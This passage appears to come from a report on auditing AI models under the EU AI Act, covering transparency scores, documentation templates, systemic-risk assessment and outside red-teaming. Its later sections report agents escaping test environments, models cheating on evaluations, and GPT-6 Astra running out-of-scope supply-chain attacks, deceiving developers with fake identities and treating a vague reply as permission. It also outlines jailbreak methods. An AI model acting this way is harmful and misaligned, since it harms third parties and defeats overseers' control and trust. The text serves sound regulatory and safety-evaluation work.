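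The same study reports that when a model is built from another model, users often cannot tell whether its refusal of certain requests comes from the original or from a later modification. A European company that modifies a Chinese open-weight model heavily enough to become the provider of the new version might therefore have to explain behaviour whose origin it cannot trace.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

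The most systematic comparison of what large developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose third edition appeared in December 2025. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover its use. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run.

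The researchers invited companies to submit their own transparency reports. Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not, so the researchers collected the information for those six themselves. They used AI agents to help with the search and reviewed what the agents found.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

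| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Mistral, a French company, is in the bottom group, so European developers are not necessarily more open. Its score fell by 37 points in a year, the largest fall of any company, although it has signed the whole Code of Practice. Signatories still scored slightly higher on average than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies.

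The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the drop since then is probably due to changes in method. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. In 2024 they had also scored only companies that submitted reports, and those companies used the reports to release new information. AI21 Labs is clearer evidence that disclosure has worsened. It gave figures for its computing power and energy in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it ranked among the three most transparent developers.

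Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. They published plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. That overlap matters because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

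The Index measures disclosure, and the researchers do not check whether the disclosures are true. A company could earn the point for training compute with a false figure. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that IBM has given an auditor a great deal to check, not that it would pass an audit.

### The Model Documentation Form

Technical documentation should contain some of what companies withhold from the public. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a form for this documentation. Signatories do not have to use the form, but they must document at least everything it covers.

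The *Model Documentation Form* opens with the names of the provider and the model, the release dates, any earlier model the new one is based on, and evidence of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's files. The next fields cover the model's architecture and size, its inputs and outputs, how the provider distributes and licenses it, its intended and forbidden uses, and the kinds of product it can be built into.

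The longest part of the form covers training. The provider describes the main steps, explains its design choices and states what the model was meant to optimise. It also lists the types and sources of data, and describes how it obtained, selected and cleaned them and what it did to detect illegal content and bias. The form ends with the time, computing power and energy used for training, and the computing power needed to run the finished model on a sample task.

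Each field has boxes that show who may see the answer, and some readers get more precise figures than others:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as one to three months | No |
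| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Categories of data source | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The AI Office sees this documentation only when it asks for it, and national authorities have to go through the AI Office. Signatories must keep old versions for ten years after a model goes on the market, so an official could compare what a company wrote in 2026 with what it writes in 2028. The Code only encourages companies to publish any of it.

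Downstream providers, such as the bank with its assistant, should receive their part of the documentation without asking. If the bank needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to meet its own legal duties, a signatory must normally answer within 14 days. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the legal minimum, which includes the number of parameters, but the Code's form gives downstream providers only a range. The bank could cite the annex and insist on the exact number, but the provider would probably reply that it is a trade secret, which Article 53 allows it to protect from customers.

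Many of the descriptions are short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture, 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices and 400 for the whole training process. The descriptions give an official an outline and some leads for her next request.

A more serious gap is that the form has no field for test results, although Article 53 requires technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation. For models with systemic risk, the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers evaluations through a separate report to the AI Office. For all other models, a provider could complete every field of the form without reporting a single test result. The official would have to request the results separately, and the wording of Article 53 gives her good grounds to do so.

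### The training-data template

The public can read much less about training data than officials can. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a provider must publish by the time it places a model on the EU market. The summary must appear on the provider's website and wherever else the provider distributes the model.

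The first section of the template identifies the provider and the model. It also covers the languages in the data, the date of the most recent data, and, in very broad bands, the amount of text, images, audio and video. The text bands are under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion, so the top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom.

The second section lists the sources, and how much the provider must reveal depends on the type of source:

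- **Public datasets:** The provider must name and link to every "large" one, meaning a dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used for training. A general description is enough for the rest.
- **Licensed data:** The provider states only that it has licences and whether they cover text, images or other material. It need not name the publishers it has paid.
- **Other private datasets:** The provider names the main ones if their use is already publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
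- **User data:** The provider states whether it trained on people's conversations with the model or on data from its other products, and describes those products.
- **Synthetic data:** If the provider trained the model on the output of other AI models, it names those that are on the market and describes the others. This could expose a company that has copied a competitor's model by training on its answers, a practice called distillation.

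The rules on scraping, the automatic collection of web pages, are the most detailed. The provider must name its crawlers, the programs that collect the pages, and give their purpose and the dates of collection. It must also describe the kinds of site they visited and how they behaved at paywalls and on sites whose owners had asked not to be crawled. Finally, it must list the top 10% of all the domain names it scraped, by the amount of content taken from each.

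If the Californian company scraped 2 million domains, it would have to list 200,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped the same 2 million would list 1,000. The biggest sites probably supply most of the text, so the longer list may cover much of the data by volume, but it will be of little help to someone who writes a small blog.

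Websites can also go unlisted when a provider uses Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Because the archive is free and compiled by a third party, it counts as a public dataset and the rules on scraping do not apply. The provider names the archive but need not list the sites inside, so the summary may omit a newspaper whose articles reached the model only through Common Crawl.

The third section describes what the provider did to respect copyright holders' opt-outs from data mining and how it removed illegal content.

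The template leaves out the exact weight the provider gave each source, the individual works used, and any material the finished model looks up while answering a question. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a domain that is missing from the list. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular book or song was used to train the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as a way for copyright holders to judge how far a provider respected the conditions for lawful data mining, which seems optimistic for those whose sites are not on the list.

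Neither the template nor the Model Documentation Form has a field for the model's behaviour. An official could read complete and accurate copies of both and still not know whether the model helps with cyberattacks or leaves its test environment.

### The first published summaries

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published training-data summaries, starting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They found none from these six, even though the duty to publish them already applied to new models and many large providers had released updated models. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. The AI Office's first requests later covered missing summaries, among other subjects.

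The search found four summaries from smaller providers and Microsoft's file for Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act. The researchers scored each of the five on up to 242 points, such as whether a field was complete, clear and easy to find.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash (Poland) | 88% | 71% |
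| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

One researcher did the scoring and a second checked it, so the exact percentages involve some judgement. They also measure how well a provider filled in the template, not how much the public learned. Bria AI did well partly because it reports using only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data.

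### Formality and trade secrets

Critics often worry that companies will treat disclosure duties of this kind as paperwork, while companies often worry about giving away secrets.

Some evidence already supports the first objection. Microsoft filled in the field about personal information without answering the question, and developers of open-weight models repeat warnings that would fit any model. A company may also fill in a form in good faith and still get it wrong because it doesn't know what is in its training data. National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model* summarises a two-year programme in which the UK's data protection regulator examined leading developers. The regulator found that many of them do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal data.

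Defenders of the duties can reply that a specific answer is useful even if the provider gives it reluctantly. If a provider lists its crawlers and the dates they ran, a website owner can check the list against her own server records. Vague answers are also riskier than they were in January 2026. Mätzler reads the first requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have their documentation ready. The Apertus summary shows that a provider can complete the template properly, although its developer, a Swiss initiative that builds its models openly, gives up less by doing so than OpenAI would.

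On balance, the critics seem right about documents that nobody challenges. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones. A regulator who accepts any completed form would probably get the same result.

Companies also have good reason to worry about secrets. Developers spend heavily on finding out which data improves a model, and a competitor could learn from a precise description of the data mix. The Commission therefore varies the detail it requires in the training-data summary. Providers must reveal the most about public datasets and the least about data obtained under private contracts, and they can keep the exact mix to themselves. More sensitive facts go into the technical documentation, which officials must keep confidential under Article 78 of the Act, so most of the concern about competitors is addressed.

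It does not remove the legal risk. A list of scraped websites identifies people who might sue, and the sums can be large. Anthropic settled one copyright case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A company might therefore call its data sources a trade secret when it is mainly afraid of lawsuits. That fear carries little weight under the Act, since one purpose of the summary is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. If the Californian company refuses to list its domains, the official can ask it to explain what a competitor would learn from them.

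Confidentiality makes mistakes harder to catch. When a developer publishes a figure, researchers, journalists and competitors can all check it. If the figure appears only in the technical documentation, a mistake may go unnoticed until the AI Office requests the file and has staff available to check it.

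## Systemic-risk assessment and how to audit a judgement

To learn how dangerous a model is, the official needs the company's systemic-risk assessment as well as the technical documentation. In the assessment, the company identifies the large-scale harm its model could cause and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. This assessment is one of four duties that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts in Article 55 of the AI Act. Providers must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

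### Systemic risk in two EU laws

The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3, in the European Commission's text, defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have an impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

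The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not tie high-impact capabilities to a fixed level, because the most advanced models keep changing. The ability to write working malware could therefore count as a systemic risk in 2026 but not in 2030, once every cheap model has it, even if the malware does just as much damage.

The Digital Services Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Its Article 34 lists four groups of risk that very large platforms and search engines must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to minors, public health and people's well-being. These risks arise from the design, operation or use of the service, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

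Grok, the chatbot inside the social network X, falls under both laws. If users ask it to undress people in photographs and then post the results, X has to assess how its service contributes to the harm. That includes how easily users can call up the chatbot, how widely the network spreads the pictures and how quickly moderators remove them, most of which an auditor can measure.

xAI, which makes the model, has to ask whether the risk is specific to the most advanced models. The European Union's *Recital 110* gives the spread of illegal content as an example of systemic risk, and the Code of Practice tells signatories to consider intimate images made without consent. But older and smaller models can make such pictures too, so xAI could consider the risk, explain why it does not meet the definition and drop it. X would still have to deal with the same images. If the model could help someone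 plan a large cyberattack, however, xAI would have to assess that risk even if nobody had ever posted anything about it on X.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act writes the uncertainty about these models into law rather than resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. Legislators had reason to want flexibility, since nobody in 2024 could have listed everything a model might do in 2026. For an auditor, this flexibility means the company decides much of what the criterion requires.

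### From a list of risks to a decision

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for models with systemic risk, describes how a signatory should carry out the assessment. The Californian company would first write a safety framework, which sets out how it manages risk across its models. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing a model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

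For each model, the company then lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and decides which of them meet the legal definition. It must always include four:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
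- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company describes scenarios in which each risk could lead to harm. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and tests what the model can do. From this it estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can express likelihood as a range of percentages and severity as a range of euros, but "probability: unlikely" is also acceptable.

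The company then decides how much risk is too much by defining tiers, usually levels of capability, for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, the company might set a tier at breaking into a well-defended network without human help in 10 of 100 attempts. In its framework, the company must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when one of its models will pass the next tier. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed some of the model's abilities and users may get around its safeguards.

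If the company finds the risks acceptable, it may go on developing, releasing or using the model. If not, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again.

The company gives the AI Office a model report by the time of release. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. The model report must justify the company's decision and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It also includes the relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

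If the model misbehaved in 25 of 500 test runs, a random sample of five would include at least one of those runs only about 23% of the time. The official would need more than 50 examples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for a larger sample, and she should probably do so for any important test.

The company must update the report if something undermines its justification, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. It only has to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

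### Reporting serious incidents

Some evidence about risk arrives only when something goes wrong. The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets these deadlines for a first report to the AI Office:

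| What the model helped to cause | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of the involvement, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. To check whether a report was late, an auditor would look for the first internal message that linked the model to the incident.

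The first report covers the harm, the events that led to it and the company's response. The company provides updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then has 60 days to submit a final report analysing the cause. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A near miss, in which serious harm could have happened but did not, has no separate deadline, although the company may have to update its model report.

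An auditor can test the company's list of incidents for gaps by comparing it with press reports, complaints from customers such as the bank, and the company's own security records.

### Checking the company's conclusion

If the company says its model never escaped in 500 test runs, the official can check the logs for an escape. She can't check in the same way whether the risk of escape is "acceptable", because the company chose the tier and the safety margin, and two competent people could disagree about whether either was strict enough.

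Companies already set these thresholds at different levels. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, partly because a model that improves other models could make them harder to control. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) compares how developers define this ability in their safety policies. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. One of Google's thresholds was a model that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost, so a model could meet Anthropic's threshold and still fall well short of Google's.

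Anthropic's published conclusion about Claude Opus 4.5 is short enough to examine part by part. On a 2026 web page titled *Model Report*, which Pistillo quotes, the company states that the model could not fully automate such an entry-level job at Anthropic. In the model's system card, Anthropic had added that models with very good scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) might not be far from the threshold. Anthropic has since released newer models, but an auditor could approach their assessments in the same way.

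The conclusion that the model was safely below the threshold depends on at least five premises. Anthropic states some of them, and the argument needs the rest:

| Premise | Can an outsider check it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Automating an entry-level research job is the right point at which to require stronger safeguards | No, but she can challenge it | Compare other companies' thresholds and ask Anthropic for its reasons |
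| Anthropic judged the model on tasks that represent the job | Partly | Ask researchers elsewhere to compare the tasks with their own work |
| Anthropic gave the model the best available scaffolding | Largely | Have an outside team build its own and see whether the model does better |
| The model could not do the whole job | Partly | Read the test logs and interview staff who used the model for research |
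| The model was far enough below the threshold to allow for mistakes | No, but she can test the reasoning | Ask which result would have changed Anthropic's decision |

An outside team can test the premise about scaffolding most thoroughly, because it can work with the released model. If the model did a junior researcher's whole job with the team's scaffolding, Anthropic's claim would be false. Failure would prove much less, since another team might still succeed. The last premise looks weakest, because Anthropic had written that the threshold might be close.

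The assessment can also go out of date. Pistillo cites research by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the length grows by about 80% in the six months between two model reports. A model well below a threshold in January could cross it by July if engineers gave it better tools, even without more training.

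Financial auditors face a similar problem when a bank estimates how many of its loans will go bad. They can't observe future losses, so they check the data, question the assumptions and compare the bank's earlier estimates with what borrowers repaid. An AI auditor can do much the same. The safety framework contains the company's forecasts of when its models will reach the next tier, and the auditor can later compare these with what happened. The company must also keep a log of changes to the framework, which the auditor can use to check whether it raised a threshold just as a model approached it.

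An auditor could conclude that the company's evidence was false or incomplete, that it ignored an unfavourable result, or that no careful reviewer could have reached its conclusion from that evidence. These findings could support a case under Article 55. A finding that she would merely have been more cautious than the company would be much harder to defend in court.

### Companies that mark their own work

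The obvious criticism is that the company chooses the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the results are good enough, and it loses money if it decides they are not. Very large platforms also assess their own risks under the Digital Services Act, but they must pay for an independent audit every year. The AI Act does not require such an audit for models.

The Code contains some checks, but the company still makes the final decision about its model. The member of the company's management who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development. If the company uses no outside evaluators, it must explain why the Code allows this. The AI Office also plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence from the provider, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

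Defenders of this arrangement reply that regulators do not know enough to set the thresholds themselves. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter lend this some support in an accompanying statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They praise the AI Office's staff but warn that nobody there is assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They also point to the legislators' threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed. Estimates suggest that hundreds could exceed it within a few years, many of them well behind the frontier. A fixed tier for cyberattacks or biological weapons could become just as outdated.

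Still, lack of knowledge is a better reason to let companies propose thresholds than to let them decide whether they have met them. The official can notice that one company's threshold for cyber offence is much looser than its competitors', and ask why, without knowing the perfect threshold. She is unusually well placed to compare them because the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks from every company that signed the chapter, while each company sees only its own framework and its competitors' public summaries. CSET describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice, so there should be more to compare than before. After a few years of comparisons, the Office could probably publish minimum thresholds, if it has the staff to read the reports.

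### Harm before release

A model can do damage before any customer has used it. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic also used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally first. An agent can also escape its test environment and attack someone else's systems, as happened to Hugging Face.

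Suppose the Californian company starts the main training run of a new model in March 2027. During a test in August, an agent running on the model breaks into a European hospital's network. The company releases the model in November.

The European Commission says in its guidelines that a model's life begins with the main training run, and that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risk from then on. The company should estimate how much computing power the run will need before it starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to exceed the threshold. On this reading, the company has duties by March. As a signatory of the Code, it would have five days to report the break-in after learning of the model's role.

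The company could reply that it owed the AI Office nothing in August. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) more broadly excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Commission relies partly on the Act's recitals, which mention risk throughout a model's life, but recitals only help interpret a law and cannot override its articles. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding on companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

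For a model the company intends to release, the Commission probably has the better argument. Article 52 requires a company to give notice once it knows its model will meet the threshold, which can happen before training ends. This early warning would make little sense if the company could ignore the risks until release. But a duty to notify is narrower than a duty to assess every test, so the company would have a serious case.

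The Commission's position is weaker if the company never releases the model. Pistillo calls the question open and sets out arguments on both sides. The Act treats a model as on the market once a company supplies it for use there "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A similar phrase in an EU law on products linked to deforestation covers goods a company uses in its own business. Pistillo adds that the Commission's guidelines list internal use as an example of placing a model on the market.

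That argument has limits. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices would fit this exception, but one that helps train its next commercial model might not, because it could be essential to that product. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and a company would surely try to describe its AI research that way.

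Pistillo's own proposal would bring much internal use under the Act, at least where the model is part of an AI system, but would exclude research and testing before internal use begins. Under this proposal, the hospital break-in could fall outside the Act if it happened before the developer's staff began using the model for their work.

The location of the users may matter too. The Commission can argue that the company has supplied the model in the EU if engineers in its Dublin office use it, but that argument is much harder to make if only staff in California can use it. The company would still have duties under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their most advanced models.

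## Red-teaming by outsiders and what its results prove

The company runs most of the tests behind its own risk assessment. Red-teaming by outsiders can give the official a different kind of evidence. In red-teaming, people or programs try to break a model's safeguards or make it behave harmfully, and they change their approach when an attempt fails.

A benchmark, by contrast, puts the same fixed questions to every model so that readers can compare the scores. A model that refuses 200 standard harmful requests may still comply with another that has been rewritten as a scene from a novel. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do at its best, such as breaking into a computer, so testers often switch off its safeguards. Penetration testers attack the company's own computers, perhaps to steal the model's weights, and may never send the model a prompt.

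Real attackers can combine software flaws with attacks on the AI model. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two software flaws that it at first thought attackers could not exploit. Its team then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer remotely and impersonate the user on other websites. A penetration test that ignored the model would probably have missed this attack.

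### One exercise, from threat to report

Suppose the Californian company says its chatbot does not help criminals write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and the AI Office appoints an outside team to check.

The team first chooses an attacker to imitate, in this case a criminal with an ordinary paid account, some programming skill and two weeks to spare. Its results will therefore apply to that kind of attacker and not to a foreign intelligence service with a hundred engineers.

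Before testing starts, the team writes down what counts as a successful attack. "A harmful answer" is too vague, so the team chooses a program that actually locks the files on an isolated test computer.

The testers then make 300 attempts, each in a new conversation. They try different languages and cover stories, split the task into harmless-looking pieces, and use another AI model to rewrite requests that failed. They record every attempt, including the ones they abandon.

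The team scores the attempts by running each program on the test computer, and two people separately judge the unclear cases. Someone should also read a sample of the full transcripts, because automatic scores can mislead. For example, a model that cheats may score well without having the skill. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

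The team's report gives the model version, the dates, the settings, the safeguards in place, and the number of attempts and successes. The company receives the working attacks so it can fix the weaknesses, but the public version of the report omits those attacks. The company's statement was false if even one program worked, but if all 300 attempts failed, the official has to work out how much that proves.

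### When a provider must bring in outsiders

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Officials should therefore have a record to request. But the article does not mention outsiders, and as worded, a company could use only its own staff.

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a signatory to have qualified, independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to running its own tests. External evaluators are not required in two situations.

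One exemption from outside testing applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on simple benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not matter for the risk. A flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor would not qualify. But the reference can be a model that reached the market before July 2025, if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A modest new model could therefore avoid outside testing by being compared with an older one that no outsider tested.

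The other is that the company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not specify how much to allow, so a company could make a token adjustment. The official should ask for the text of the call, the list of applicants and the reason for rejecting each one. Stricter AI Office criteria for evaluators will make it easier for companies to claim that nobody suitable applied.

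Evaluators must get adequate time, computing power and access to the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Without the evaluators' express permission, the company may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's replies, because it could use them to train the model to pass that particular test.

While experts were still drafting the Code, the *Position Statement* from the think tank interface called mandatory outside assessment arguably the most contentious measure of all. Industry representatives opposed it. The dispute could return with companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek. The European Commission calls external evaluators a "key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and cites Article 55(1)(b). That provision requires a provider to assess and reduce the risk but does not mention external evaluators.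 Meta could argue that its own staff are good enough, and the Commission could answer that Meta has not shown an adequate alternative to the Code.

### How much a clean result proves

Even if all 300 attempts to get ransomware from the chatbot fail, later attempts may occasionally succeed. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. For *p* = 1%, this is about 5%, and for higher values of *p* it is lower still. The upper limit on *p* is therefore about 1%, with 95% confidence.

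Dividing three by the number of clean attempts gives a rough upper limit on the true escape rate. The company says its model never escaped in 500 test runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk, because attackers can try again. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

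| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Some behaviour is too rare for a few hundred tests to detect reliably. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's pre-release simulation of its own coding tasks produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. An outside team that ran 300 such tasks would have had an 83% chance of seeing no flags.

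All of these figures assume independent attempts, but testers can violate that assumption by repeating requests. Suppose the team wrote only ten different requests and sent each one 30 times, for a total of 300 attempts. If success depends mainly on the wording, these count as only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is about 26% instead of 1%.

Attackers break the assumption in a more dangerous way, because they learn. An attacker who fails 50 times may discover which words trigger the refusal, so her 51st attempt has better odds than her first. She may also find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards for almost any request. She and everyone she shares it with will then succeed nearly every time.

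The time a skilled team needs to break a model's safeguards is therefore often more useful to know than the percentage of attempts that succeed. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. Two months later, AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may not be much of a barrier for long.

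### AISI's tests of 2026

Britain's AISI has published some of the most detailed outside tests of American models. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, European authorities had no direct access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Officials in Brussels may therefore have to start from British results. Most of these cover a model's ability to carry out attacks or what it does without permission, so officials would need separate evidence of how well its safeguards resist misuse.

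AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In short exercises, the model had to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. It succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert level, a level at which no model had completed any task before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where the full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours, according to AISI. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model.

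Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. The test showed that the model could carry out the attack, but not how reliably. AISI had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

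Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An auditor who had written in April that the model "cannot attack industrial systems" would soon have had to withdraw that claim. The improvement on The Last Ones is less certain, since a rise from three successes in ten to six can easily happen by chance.

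#### Attacks nobody asked for

In another evaluation, AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it disabled the misuse filters, or classifiers, on OpenAI's model. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, which it had not set out to measure. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not. But as OpenAI points out, it had not explicitly told them how they could and could not use the internet.

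AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for this kind of behaviour before its public release, again without the classifiers, in a simulation where no real system could be harmed. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker plants harmful code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews.

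GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. OpenAI could fairly object that this reply is ambiguous. AISI partly addressed this by rewriting the instructions to put only listed, local parts of the environment in scope, and the model still occasionally completed an attack.

OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right, because OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, while AISI simulated a security challenge with a forbidden route to the goal. An auditor could accept OpenAI's claim for coding work but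 should not accept it as a general statement about the model.

#### A network without a planted weakness

In December 2026 AISI published a harder test. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI built with no deliberate route for an attacker. The models started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

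| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
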